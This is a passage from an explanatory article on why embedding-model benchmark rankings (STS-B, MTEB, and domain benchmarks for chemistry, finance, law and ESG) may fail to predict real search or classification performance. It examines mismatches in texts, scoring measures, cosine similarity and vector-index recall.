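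Input limits can also make performance drop more for some models than for others. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a maximum number it can accept. Many of the models in ChemTEB accept at most 512, while the Nomic and OpenAI embedding models accept about 8,000. Two of ChemTEB's datasets consist of safety data sheets with a median length of over 1,000 tokens. A model with the lower limit reads less than half of a typical sheet, so it would miss a line about protective gloves near the end. STS sentences are far shorter than 512 tokens, so STS scores don't reflect this difference.

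A higher limit only helps if the extra text matters. Bommarito ran one model with limits of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and its average score changed by 0.0006. The median SHELF document has 326 words, so most documents fitted within either limit. The experiment doesn't cover an increase from 512 tokens, which might affect the help pages.

Rare terms also cause unequal drops. A model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, typically breaks an unfamiliar chemical name into fragments, and some models handle fragments better than others. *ChEmbed* (2025) therefore tries adding new tokens to an existing model before training it on chemistry. But some terms are so unfamiliar that every model fails. ChemTEB includes a task with SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters (ethanol is "CCO"). Models had to match these strings with names, descriptions or formulas,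 and the best of the 34 scored 0.006 out of 1. Scores this close to zero are of little use for judging which model handles chemistry best.

### Source and genre

The engineer can first check where the texts come from and what kind of writing they are by reading a few dozen benchmark items next to a few dozen help pages and real customer queries. STS-B's headlines and photo captions, for example, are very different from a customer query like "error 403 after update".

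A benchmark can cover the same subject as a task but use a different kind of text. ChemTEB's classification datasets come mostly from Wikipedia articles about chemistry, and models generally score higher on them than on MTEB's classification datasets. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues attribute this to the general nature of Wikipedia's prose. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* adds that embedding models have often trained on Wikipedia, which gives them a natural advantage on its texts. ChemTEB's two original search tests are also mainly encyclopedic, so *ChEmbed* introduces another, with 69,457 paragraphs from chemistry papers. For someone who wants to search research papers, the newer test is the closer match.

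Models can rank differently on different genres of text, even within one subject. *DisastIR* (Yin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on several kinds of disaster-related search. At finding passages that answer questions, NV-Embed-v2 scored 74.8, slightly above the overall leader, inf-retriever-v1, at 74.2. At searching Twitter posts, NV-Embed-v2 scored only 43.2, behind at least 14 other models, while inf-retriever-v1 scored 69.3. Genre may not be the only cause, because what counts as a relevant result also differs between the two searches.

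### Length

The second check is to count the words in each text and compare the distributions, not just the averages. A set of help pages that averages 300 words might consist of many short answers and a few very long manuals, and only the manuals would exceed a model's input limit.

STS-B sentences average 11.4 words, and the captions among them only 9.1. Sentences in the translation task that Abe and colleagues studied average 23.4. To test whether this difference makes STS scores worse at predicting how well models score translations, they made seven overlapping subsets of the translation data, based on the average length of the two sentences in each pair. The first covers lengths below 40 words and the last 30 to 70. They chose the pairs in each subset with the STS length distribution in mind, so the first subset closely matches STS in length, averaging 11.6 words, while the last averages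 33.2. They then computed ρ between the models' STS scores and their scores on each subset.

The correlation fell as the sentences got longer, both overall and within each of the news, forum and caption parts of STS. The shortest and longest subsets have nearly the same number of pairs (481 and 465), so noise is unlikely to explain the difference in correlation between them.

For passage retrieval, the same kind of test showed no trend. Abe and colleagues divided the data by passage length into subsets averaging 16 to 47 words, but could not match the STS distribution because the passages are too long. The result is hard to interpret because the subset with the shortest passages has 67 pairs and the one with the longest has 932. Small test sets pull correlations towards zero, so noise may have lowered the correlation for short passages and hidden a real decline for long ones. Length may also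 matter less for retrieval.

FinMTEB's sentences are about 45% longer than MTEB's, but its words are barely longer, averaging 5.1 characters compared with 4.9. Its grammar is somewhat more complex, with an average distance of 2.85 between a word and the word it depends on, compared with 2.49 in MTEB. Tang and Yang did not test whether any of these differences changed the models' ranking.

### Vocabulary coverage

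The third check is how many of the task's words appear in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues had named low overlap between texts as a likely reason for the weak correlations of STS, and Abe and colleagues tried to test it. For each pair of texts $s$ and $s'$ in the task, they calculated

$$\text{coverage}(s,s')=\frac{|(s\cup s')\cap V_{\text{STS}}|}{|s\cup s'|}$$

Here $s\cup s'$ is the set of words that appear in at least one of the two texts, and $V_{\text{STS}}$ is the set of all words in the benchmark. Vertical bars denote the number of words in a set.

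Say a customer searches for "reset my router password", and the right help page is titled "How to reset the admin password on your router". The query and title together contain ten different words. If the benchmark contains all of them except "router" and "admin", the coverage is 8/10, or 0.8.

The formula gives "router" and "my" equal weight, although "router" matters much more to the search. It also counts a word as covered even if the benchmark uses it only in another sense. Tang and Yang give the example of "liability", which they describe as negative in finance but neutral in general use, where it means legal responsibility. For the help pages, a list of the most frequent missing words would probably be more useful than the average coverage. Abe and colleagues found that the words separating STS from their two tasks were largely proper nouns. On the help pages, many of these words would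 be product names.

Average coverage was 0.88 for the translations and 0.84 for retrieval. Abe and colleagues then took the 100 pairs with the highest coverage and the 100 with the lowest from each task, and computed ρ with STS scores for each group. If gaps in vocabulary weaken the link, ρ should be higher in the high-coverage group. They also repeated the translation test with each part of STS-B, using only that part's vocabulary and scores:

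| Task | Part of STS-B | Average coverage | ρ, high coverage | ρ, low coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | All | 0.84 | 0.851 | 0.673 |
| Scoring translations | All | 0.88 | 0.272 | 0.276 |
| Scoring translations | News | 0.85 | 0.438 | 0.373 |
| Scoring translations | Forums | 0.72 | 0.779 | 0.458 |
| Scoring translations | Captions | 0.52 | 0.046 | 0.177 |

The retrieval result fits the hypothesis, but the overall translation result doesn't. Abe and colleagues suggest that mixing three kinds of text in STS obscured the effect for translations, which all come from news. The news and forum rows support this explanation, but the caption row counts against it.

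In the table, the news pairs in STS-B share the translations' genre and cover more of their vocabulary than the forum pairs do, but the forum pairs were better predictors of translation scoring. The difference could be due to chance, since the approximate 95% intervals for the high-coverage groups overlap (0.03 to 0.72 for news and 0.54 to 0.90 for forums). Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a benchmark in the task's genre will predict best.

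The models' scores are noisy with only 100 pairs. In translation scoring, each model's score is a correlation, and a correlation of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 pairs, compared with less than 0.01 with the full set of 3,793. This noise may be why ρ is about 0.27 in both overall translation groups but 0.40 in the full set. The retrieval difference is also uncertain because the intervals overlap, at 0.66 to 0.94 for high coverage and 0.34 to 0.86 for low coverage.

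Coverage also varies with length, because longer sentence pairs are more likely to include rare words. The high-coverage groups may therefore contain shorter texts, in which case the test partly measures length again. Abe and colleagues conclude that length and vocabulary contribute to the gap between STS and the tasks, but they leave checking for causal effects and controlling for other variables to future work.

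Their results also show that a larger difference in texts doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in the models' order. The retrieval passages are much longer than the translations, and the words in the retrieval data average 10.1 letters, compared with 7.3 in the translations and 7.0 in STS. Yet STS predicted retrieval better than it predicted translation scoring. If the help pages fail all three checks, the engineer has a good reason to test the models on them, but can't yet conclude that the leaderboard's order is wrong.

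### Word counts and annual reports

A word-count method beat every neural model on FinMTEB's English STS datasets. It represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and needs no training. The standard phrases in annual reports help this method, and they also give neural models little to distinguish one report from another.

This is a plausible case of unequal drops, but it rests on two datasets, FINAL and FinSTS, that both come from company reports. Word counts don't have an advantage on financial text in general. On FinMTEB's ten English retrieval datasets, they scored 0.21 and the best neural model scored 0.75. The two similarity datasets may also measure something unusual, since FinSTS is about detecting subtle shifts of meaning between reports. That would be a property mismatch in addition to the difference in texts.

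Word counts can also do well outside finance. On SHELF, a word-count method that gives more weight to rare words ranked third of 25 methods at identifying a document's subject. But a related method designed for search ranked between 23rd and last on the three retrieval tasks.

The FinMTEB figures are best taken from the paper's main results table, because some figures in the text disagree with the table. The similarity score for bge-large-en-v1.5 is 0.3396 in the table but 0.6692 in the text, which would put it above the word counts' 0.4845. The text also gives the best neural model's score as 0.4342, although a model called Echo scored 0.4380. The table is internally consistent, since bge-large's seven scores average 0.630, as printed, and would average 0.677 if the similarity score were 0.6692. The paper's claim that word counts beat every neural model is also true only with the table's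 figures.

### Order and level in specialised benchmarks

Papers introducing a benchmark for a single field usually claim that general benchmarks are not enough. Their evidence is often that models score lower in the field, but this doesn't show that the models rank differently there. Scores aren't always lower, either. On the chemistry benchmark ChemTEB, models score much lower than on the general benchmark MTEB in pair classification, where they decide whether two texts are related, but mostly higher in retrieval. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues plot models' scores on both benchmarks but don't report a rank correlation, so the comparison doesn't show whether a chemist could use MTEB to pick the right model.

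SHELF provides better evidence about the order of models. Bommarito tested 24 embedding models on SHELF's machine-written documents, on passages from Project Gutenberg books and on real catalogue records. The texts differ a lot, and so do the scores. For 21 of the models, the average score for identifying subjects was 0.80 on SHELF, 0.43 on the books and 0.52 on the records. Yet the models' order on SHELF had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their order on the books and 0.77 with their order on the records. The correlation between the books and the records was 0.96. The other subject tests, including retrieval and clustering, gave correlations between 0.81 and 0.95 for SHELF with the two collections.

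So someone choosing among these models for a library could have used any of the three collections and got a similar ranking, even though a SHELF score gives almost no indication of the accuracy to expect. Some of the agreement comes from weak models that rank low in all three collections. Without the three weakest, the lowest correlation was 0.66, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.93. The largest model had 596 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the study doesn't show whether rankings also carry over among the much larger models at the top of current leaderboards.

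The opposite happened in a benchmark of environmental, social and governance (ESG) information, the kind found in companies' sustainability reports. *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (Saad, Cretì and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in English and Italian. The average nDCG was only 0.01 lower in Italian, but the change varied by model. Google's gemini-embedding-001 lost 0.044 and fell from fifth place to thirteenth, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gained slightly and rose from fourth to first. The squared differences in rank add up to 172, so the rank correlation ρ is 0.62, with an approximate interval of 0.14 to 0.87.

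These rankings are fragile because the test is easy. Each query has only three texts, one highly relevant, one moderately relevant and one irrelevant. A model that always put the irrelevant text last and ordered the other two at random would get an average nDCG of 0.957. The English scores range from 0.952 to 0.983. The queries and texts may also not resemble real sustainability reports, because a language model wrote them, although an expert reviewed them all. The study doesn't compare its ranking with a general benchmark, so it is evidence about the effect of changing languages, not of moving from general texts to ESG texts.

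For legal texts, a direct comparison with MTEB is available for only two models. Butler, Butler and Malec (2025), in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)*, tested 21 models on ten legal datasets, including court decisions, tax guidance and contracts. At the time, Google's Gemini Embedding was first on MTEB and Voyage 3.5 was 23rd. On MLEB, Voyage 3.5 came third with 84.1 and Gemini Embedding came seventh with 80.9. The order of the two models reversed, but Voyage 3.5's jump from 23rd to third is misleading, because many of the models ahead of it on MTEB may not be among MLEB's 21. Butler and colleagues don't give a correlation between the two benchmarks across all the models they tested.

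Butler and colleagues attribute the change to training, since the top three models on MLEB were all optimised to some extent for law. There are other possible explanations. They point out that the terms of service of Voyage AI, Google and Jina allow these companies by default to train on at least some customers' data, which could include benchmark texts. Butler and colleagues also work for Isaacus, whose model, Kanon 2 Embedder, came first by 0.3 points.

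Two legal benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Butler and colleagues inspected two English datasets in MTEB's legal subset and found many queries paired with irrelevant passages. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026) reports scores for three general models on both MLEB and the MTEB subset. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large beats Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B on MLEB by 70.8 to 69.9 but loses on the MTEB subset by 59.4 to 62.2. BGE-M3 comes last on both. These MLEB scores are 7 to 8 points lower than those Butler and colleagues report for the same models, so the two papers' figures shouldn't be mixed, but both papers rank the three models in the same order on MLEB.

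## Comparing what the score rewards with what the task uses

A benchmark made entirely of help pages and real customer queries could still rank the wrong search model first if its score depended on something the search box doesn't use. Three features of STS scores could cause this property mismatch. The scores depend on the ranking of all sentence pairs, compare embeddings by raw cosine, and treat ratings made under vague instructions as the correct answers.

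### The order of dissimilar pairs

Suppose people rate six help articles 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for closeness to a customer's query, and two systems rank the articles by similarity to that query. The table lists the human ratings in each system's order, starting with the article the system ranks as most similar.

| System | Ratings in the system's order | Spearman's ρ | nDCG@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
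| B | 5, 4, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

System A swaps the best article with the third best and ranks the rest correctly. System B ranks the best two correctly and puts the other four in reverse order. The squared differences in rank add up to 8 for A and 20 for B, so A has the higher ρ. But if the search page shows only two results, B's page has the best two articles, while A's leaves out the best one. On nDCG@2, A gets (3 + 4)/(5 + 4), or 0.78, and B gets a perfect score.

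The choice of measure also matters for real systems. Reimers and colleagues re-ranked the 88 sets of results from the 2012 STS contest with other measures. Replacing Pearson correlation with Spearman's ρ moved a system by 6.6 places on average and by 21 at most. Replacing it with nDCG over all pairs moved systems by 19.0 places on average, and using nDCG over only the top 3, 5 and 10 pairs moved them by 29.4. Two random orders of 88 systems would differ by 29.3 places on average, so the contest ranking apparently did not predict which systems were best at picking out the closest pairs. Some of the movement is noise, because ten pairs are very few to score a system on.

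Wang and colleagues argue that most applications don't need to rank dissimilar pairs. In their view, a good embedding model only has to place similar texts close together and keep dissimilar ones farther apart than some threshold.

### Sixteen measures on the same data

Reimers and colleagues also tested which measures predict task performance. They ran 14 similarity systems on the 2012 STS data, ranked the systems by each of 16 measures, and compared each ranking with the systems' order on three tasks. Every measure used the same sentence pairs, ratings and system outputs, so mismatched texts can't explain why some measures predicted better than others.

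- *Text reuse:* sort 95 short answers to computer-science questions into four levels of copying from Wikipedia. The systems' accuracy ranged from 43% to 70%.
- *Related or not:* decide whether two articles from the German newspaper *Die Zeit* are related, judging by links that the journalists had added. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 77%.
- *Article search:* find a related article in a larger set. Accuracy on 100 articles ranged from 6% to 67%.

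Several of the measures use F1, a common score for classification. The researchers count a pair as low-similarity if its score is below 1.5 and as high-similarity if it is above 3.5. For low-similarity pairs, precision $P$ is the share of the pairs a system puts below 1.5 that people also rated below 1.5. Recall $R$ is the share of the pairs people rated below 1.5 that the system also puts there. F1 is their harmonic mean:

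$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose people rate 100 pairs below 1.5. If a system rates 80 pairs below 1.5, and 60 of them are among those 100, then its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

These are the rank correlations between the systems' order on the STS data and their order on each task, for six of the measures:

| Measure on the STS data | Text reuse | Related or not | Article search |
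|---|---|---|---|
| F1, low-similarity pairs | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Harmonic mean of low and high F1 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| nDCG, average for the top 3, 5 and 10 pairs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Spearman's ρ | −0.34 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| F1, high-similarity pairs | −0.52 | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Neither Pearson correlation nor Spearman's ρ was useful for choosing a system, but F1 for low-similarity pairs was fairly useful. The system that ranked first on all three tasks did not rank first on the STS data by any measure. Another system ranked first on the STS data by several measures but finished sixth, ninth and twelfth on the tasks.

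These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 14 systems. The approximate 95% interval is 0.30 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.72, and −0.05 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.50 on text reuse. The best of 16 measures also tends to look better than it would on new data. The three tasks ranked the systems similarly (ρ between 0.70 and 0.91), so low-similarity F1's good results on all three are not independent confirmations.

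Measures that focus on the most similar pairs predicted article search poorly, even though that task uses only the closest match. The correlation was only 0.34 for nDCG on the top pairs and was negative for high-similarity F1. This may be because a search fails whenever an unrelated article gets a high score, and it is low-similarity F1 that tests whether unrelated pairs reliably get low scores. Some of the differences between the F1 measures may also arise because the borders at 1.5 and 3.5 are arbitrary and F1 penalises a system whose scores are too high or too low, even if their order is perfect.

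### Three questions about a task

No measure was best for every task, so Reimers and colleagues propose choosing one by asking three questions about the task:

1. Does it compare a text with one other text or with many?
2. Does it use all the results, only the *k* best, or only those above a threshold?
3. Does it use the similarity value itself, the rank, or a class such as "similar" or "not similar"?

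Only nine combinations of answers are plausible. For example, a single comparison can't produce a ranking. The table gives the recommended measure for each, with some rows combined:

| Texts compared with | Results used | Information used | Recommended measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or many | All | Value | Pearson correlation |
| One or many | All | Class | Harmonic mean of low and high F1 |
| Many | All | Rank | nDCG or Spearman's ρ |
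| Many | *k* best | Rank | nDCG for the top *k* |
| Many | *k* best | Value | Harmonic mean of Pearson correlation and undiscounted nDCG for the top *k* |
| Many | Above a threshold | Value | Harmonic mean of both F1 scores and Pearson correlation |
| Many | Above a threshold | Rank | Harmonic mean of both F1 scores and Spearman's ρ |

The search box on the help pages compares a query with many articles and shows perhaps the ten best. Customers see the order of these articles but not their cosine similarities, so the recommended measure is nDCG@10.

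Suppose a translation agency wants software to score machine translations. The software compares each translation with one human translation and reports their similarity as a quality score. Because the task makes one comparison per translation, uses all the results and uses the similarity value itself, the recommended measure is Pearson correlation.

The recommendations are plausible but have hardly been tested. Article search has the same answers as the search box, yet nDCG for the top pairs predicted performance on article search less well than low-similarity F1 did. The researchers left a thorough evaluation to future work.

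Scoring STS with nDCG instead of Spearman's ρ also doesn't make it a test of search. In search, a model only has to order the articles for one query at a time, but in STS it has to score unrelated pairs on a common scale, such as two headlines about an election and two captions about a dog. A model whose cosines run high for some queries and low for others could be excellent at search and still lose points on STS under either measure.

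### Which similarity ratings matter for translation

Abe and colleagues used Pearson correlation for both STS and translation scoring, but their models' STS-B scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with their translation scores. By the three questions, Pearson correlation on STS should suit translation scoring, though the questions don't cover how similar the compared texts are. A machine translation usually resembles the human one, so the software has to tell good matches from slightly worse ones.

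BERTScore can miss differences in translation quality that matter to human raters. For example, a human translator wrote "Fresh fruit was replaced with cheaper dried fruit" and a machine wrote "Fresh fruit is cheap dried fruit instead". People rated the machine's version −0.83 on a scale from −1.81 to 1.44, and rated a translation about a heart drug 0.49. BERTScore gave both translations a similarity of 0.94.

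Abe and colleagues suspected that STS pairs with low ratings don't help much in choosing a model for this task. They split STS-B into five bands by human rating and the translations into quarters by quality, scored their models on each part, and computed ρ between every band and every quarter. Only scores on the two bands above 3 correlated strongly with scores on all four quarters. Correlations for the lower bands were near zero or negative. The top two bands contain 3,808 of the 8,628 pairs, so more than half of STS-B either didn't help predict translation scores or made the prediction worse.

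Noise is an unlikely explanation. Each band covers about one point on the scale, so the useful bands don't have a wider range of ratings than the others. The top band also has slightly fewer pairs (1,491) than the band from 2 to 3 (1,672), yet of these two, only the top band was useful.

The pattern was less clear within each genre. For news, which is also the genre of the translations, the middle band had a strong negative correlation. For forum posts, only the very high and very low bands correlated with the translations. The forum bands have only 135 to 275 pairs each, so their results are noisy.

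Abe and colleagues conclude that STS can't test fine distinctions among very similar sentences. They suggest making the scale finer at the top and possibly leaving out the low bands. Their results fit leaving out the low bands better than refining the top, because the existing ratings above 3 already tracked translation scoring.

The two studies tested different abilities, so low-similarity pairs could be useless here even though low-similarity F1 was among the best measures for Reimers and colleagues. F1 measures how well a system separates the dissimilar pairs from the others, while the band test measures how well it ranks the dissimilar pairs among themselves. Together, the results support the view that a model has to keep dissimilar texts away from similar ones but doesn't need to rank the dissimilar ones.

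### Directions that cosine hides

An STS score depends only on the cosines between embeddings. Many downstream tests instead train a classifier, which learns a weight for every number in the embedding. It can therefore ignore large numbers that are irrelevant to the task and give more weight to small ones that are relevant.

Suppose a toy model produces two numbers per sentence. The first depends on the sentence's length and the second on whether the opinion is positive:

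| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "A superb film" | (−9, 1) |
| "I enjoyed every minute of this film" | (9, 1) |
| "I was bored for most of this film" | (9, −1) |

The two longer sentences have a cosine of (81 − 1)/82, or 0.98, although they express opposite opinions. The two positive sentences have a cosine of −0.98. This model would score very poorly on a similarity benchmark. But a classifier can sort all three sentences correctly by giving the first number a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1.

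Something similar may explain the most extreme result in Wang and colleagues' comparison of six models. BERT-cls, the vector of BERT's start marker, came last on STS-B with a score of 20 but first on the film-review task SST2. The vector must contain information about opinions, since a simple classifier could find it. The researchers didn't examine which directions cosine similarity failed to capture, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for this model.

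*Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings* (Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych, 2019) gives more direct evidence for other models. It tested nine models on STS-B before and after normalising their embeddings. The normalisation subtracted the average from each number, divided the result by that number's standard deviation across embeddings, and scaled every vector to unit norm. In the toy example, dividing the first number by 9 has a similar effect. The embeddings become (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both cosines above become 0, so length no longer outweighs opinion.

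Normalisation raised the STS-B score of averaged GloVe vectors from 0.41 to 0.62 and left the scores of three of the nine models unchanged. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 29 points to 9, and Sent2Vec overtook USE, the original leader. Most of the gap had come from the scale of the numbers, which a classifier can learn to correct. When Eger and colleagues trained a classifier or a similarity function on the embeddings, most models still benefited from normalisation, but often much less.

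Tests that train a classifier can also have a property mismatch. SentEval, the toolkit behind most of the classification tasks that Wang and colleagues used, trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding. This favours longer embeddings, which give the classifier more numbers to use. Eger and colleagues found that USE and Sent2Vec had little or no advantage over averaged word vectors of the same length. A company that trains a larger neural network on the embeddings might therefore rank the models differently.

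The classification tasks may also reward superficial features. Using another group's results for 11 models, Eger and colleagues compared accuracy on such tasks with how well a classifier could predict various features of a sentence from its embedding. The average correlation was highest for sentence length, at 0.83, and lowest for word content (which words the sentence contains), at 0.04. But a different study of more than 40 similar models had found the highest correlation for word content, so the result depends heavily on the models tested.

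### Whitening

Whitening is a more thorough version of the same correction. It rotates and rescales a set of embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction and no two dimensions are correlated. It raised the score of averaged BERT vectors from 47 to 72 on STS-B but lowered it from 85 to 80 on SST2. Whitening only transforms the existing numbers, so the STS-B score rose because cosine similarity captured more of the meaning already in the vectors.

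To find where the gain comes from, Wang and colleagues split STS-B into four overlapping bands of similarity, drew 3,000 pairs from each, and tested models with and without whitening or related methods. These methods mainly improved results on the less similar pairs, such as those rated between 0 and 2. Two models that also do well on downstream tasks, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE (another BERT model with further training on sentences), beat the untreated models in every band. These results fit the idea that whitening helps models rank less similar pairs, a ranking that tasks rarely use.

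The effect varies by task. The untreated version of a model was better in 88% of comparisons on SST2, but in only 55% on product reviews. These percentages count how often the untreated version was better, not how much better it was.

Whitening also loses its advantage when the similarity score uses distance instead of cosine. Wang and colleagues scored five BERT-based models on STS-B with both cosine and a similarity based on the straight-line distance $d$ between two vectors, $1/(1+d)$:

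| Model | Rank by cosine | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 1 | 2 |
| SimCSE | 2 | 1 |
| BERT-whitening | 3 | 5 |
| BERT-flow | 4 | 4 |
| BERT-avg | 5 | 3 |

BERT-flow is a learned method with a similar aim to whitening. Both methods beat the plain average they start from when scored by cosine, but do worse than it when scored by distance. The researchers infer that some models are overfitted to cosine.

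The disagreement can only come from the lengths of the vectors. If two vectors $a$ and $b$ both have length 1, then

$$d^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

so a higher cosine always means a smaller distance, and both give the same order. Many current embedding models produce vectors of length 1, and for them the choice makes no difference to a rank correlation.

If the search box on the help pages uses cosine, a test with cosine is the relevant one, so a model that works only with cosine isn't necessarily at fault. It matters more that the researchers fitted the whitening and BERT-flow to the benchmark's own sentences, though without the ratings. A company would have to fit them to its own texts, and the gain there could be smaller.

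### Vague rating levels

An STS score also depends on how annotators interpreted the rating scale. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators had to give a 2 to sentence pairs that share some details and a 1 to pairs on the same topic. Sentences on the same topic often share details, so two careful annotators can easily disagree. Averaging five ratings reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't help if most annotators misread the scale in the same questionable way.

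Raters may also confuse similarity with relatedness and score opposites such as "hot" and "cold" too high. In an older dataset of word pairs, people rated "stock" and "oil" at 6.34 out of 10 and "stock" and "egg" at 1.81. They were evidently thinking of the stock market, not of what a supermarket has in stock. A model scores well on these pairs if its ratings reflect the same sense of "stock", whether or not that sense suits the task.

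Wang and colleagues think people are better at comparing several candidates with one reference, such as deciding whether "trophy" or "cucumber" is closer to "cup", than at comparing two unrelated pairs. STS requires the harder comparison because it puts all its pairs on one scale. Abe and colleagues see a particular problem between scores of 2 and 3, where the definition jumps from "not equivalent" to "roughly equivalent". They suggest this jump may explain the strange results for some of their bands.

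There is little evidence that vague ratings put models in the wrong order. STR's correlations with the eight classification tasks were worse than those of STS-B, even though STR is the newer dataset and its annotators compared pairs with each other, which should have given it an advantage. Better ratings evidently don't help much if the score still rewards ordering all pairs correctly.

### Opposites and word order

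Later research has tested specific properties of embeddings one at a time. In *ALIGN-SIM*, Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) changed sentences in controlled ways and measured how far the embeddings moved in 13 models. Five of the models were dedicated sentence-embedding models, such as Sentence-BERT, and the other eight were based on large language models.

The tests have five criteria. A model should place paraphrases closer together than random pairs, and its output should barely change when synonyms replace a few words. It should place a sentence with a negation close to a paraphrase without one. It should also place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a version with one word replaced by its opposite, or to a version with some words reordered. No model met all five criteria, although most did well on SentEval.

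The test with opposites is the most relevant to a search engine. "Fewer than a dozen FBI agents" and "More than a dozen FBI agents" differ by one word, while a good paraphrase may differ by many. Most models placed the sentence with the opposite meaning closer to the original than they placed the paraphrase. Only LLaMA 2 could separate the two to some extent, and its SentEval average of 86.5% was unremarkable. On the help pages, a search using a model with this weakness could return an article about turning notifications off when the user asked how to turn them on. A benchmark without such pairs wouldn't reveal the problem.

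When Mahajan and colleagues swapped words within a sentence, the dedicated embedding models mostly failed to detect the change. Several language models did better, probably because they were trained to predict each word from the ones before it.

The results for synonyms are less reliable. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 had the highest SentEval average, 90.2%, but scored only 0.24 to 0.26 on the synonym test, while Sentence-BERT scored 0.69 to 0.91. The test multiplies a model's average cosine for synonym pairs by 1 minus its average cosine for random pairs. If a model's random pairs average 0.73, it can't score above 0.27, even if every synonym pair has a cosine of 1. The OpenAI model may therefore have scored close to the highest value it could reach. High cosines for random pairs don't harm a search engine as long as the right article has a higher one, so the test partly measures something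 that search doesn't use.

### Accuracy in vector search

A similar mismatch occurs when engineers choose the software that searches stored embeddings. Comparing a query with every vector takes too long in a very large collection, so most systems use an index that finds the nearest vectors only approximately. The usual accuracy measure is recall@*k*, the share of the *k* actual nearest vectors that the index returns. It counts the nearest vectors as the right answers, whether or not they are what the user wanted. Recall and application results can be measured on the same data, so if they rank the indexes differently, the difference isn't due to different texts or images.

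*Reveal Hidden Pitfalls and Navigate Next Generation of Vector Similarity Search* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Iceberg, a benchmark that compares recall with application results. It covers 13 search methods and eight datasets for recognising images and faces, finding text and recommending products. Ranking the methods by application results instead of recall changed their order substantially. In face recognition, the index NSG reached 99% recall faster than its rival RaBitQ. But only 90% of the faces NSG returned belonged to the right person, and RaBitQ reached that 90% faster.

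ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, was a more extreme case. With straight-line distance, recall was close to the share of images from the right category. With the inner product, which is cosine similarity without the division by length, recall was 99.9% but fewer than 1% of the images came from the right category. The index found almost all the images with the highest inner products, but the inner product was the wrong similarity measure for those embeddings. This may be because long vectors get high inner products with many queries.

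A perfect index can't make up for embeddings that don't suit the task. In *VecDBLens* (2026), an exact search through about 1.26 million news images put the right image first for only 408 of 20,000 captions (2.04%), even though exact search has 100% recall of nearest neighbors by definition.

Recall can also make an index look worse than it is. Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, took 250 questions and found the 100 nearest of 8.8 million text passages for each. A language model then judged which of these were relevant. About 40% of the questions had at most 15 relevant passages, so most of the passages that recall counted as correct for them were irrelevant. For questions with fewer than 20 relevant passages, an approximate index had a recall of 0.76 but found 90% of the relevant passages. The irrelevant passages were nearly tied in similarity,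 so small errors could push some of them out of the top 100. As with STS, much of the score depended on the order of texts that nobody needed. Tuning the index to find relevant passages reduced the computation needed for searching by 14% without losing any more of them.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, argue that low recall often does no harm. When they lowered recall from 1.0 to 0.4 on four image datasets, the share of returned images with the right label barely changed. The quality of a language model's answers based on retrieved texts was also stable. They prefer a measure that compares the distances of the returned vectors with those of the true nearest ones. If the two nearest vectors are at distances of 1.00 and 1.01 and the index returns two others at 1.02 and 1.03, recall is 0, but their measure gives 0.98.

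This works well when many items are equally good, as with thousands of pictures of the same digit. It is riskier when only one item meets the need. *Towards Robustness* (2025) notes that average recall can hide queries for which the index finds almost nothing. An index with a recall of 0.9 on every query has the same average as one that finds everything for 90% of queries and nothing for the rest. In a test with questions that required several searches, an index with an average recall of 0.85 led to answers as accurate as one with 0.9. On the help pages, a customer asking about error 403 may need one particular article, and a different article at nearly the same distance could be useless.

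## Finding out which mismatch is responsible

Across 67 models, STS-B scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with scores on the film-review task SST2. Corpus mismatch could explain this, because STS-B consists mostly of news and captions. So could property mismatch, because an STS-B score depends on how a model orders dissimilar pairs, which doesn't affect a classifier's accuracy. Telling the two causes apart requires changing the texts and the scoring rule separately.

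### A two-by-two comparison

Suppose a benchmark has a ρ of 0.30 with search results on the help pages. The engineer could apply the benchmark's scoring rule to sentences from the help pages, and score the models on search among the benchmark's own sentences. Another search test on the help pages, with fresh queries, would change both things at once. The engineer then runs the same models on every test and correlates each set of scores with the original search results. These made-up numbers show what might come out:

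| Texts | Scoring rule | ρ if the texts are the problem | ρ if the rule is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Help pages | Benchmark | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Benchmark | Search | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Help pages | Search | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The 0.30 is the same in both columns, so it can't show which mismatch is responsible. Noise keeps even two tests of the same kind from agreeing perfectly, so the last row shows how high ρ can get when only the queries differ. If neither change raises ρ much alone but the two together do, both mismatches are responsible.

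Filling in the whole table is expensive. For example, applying the STS rule to help pages means paying people to rate pairs of sentences from those pages. Most studies have changed only the texts or only the rule.

### EvalRank

Wang and colleagues changed the rule. Their alternative to STS scoring, EvalRank, turns similarity data into a search test:

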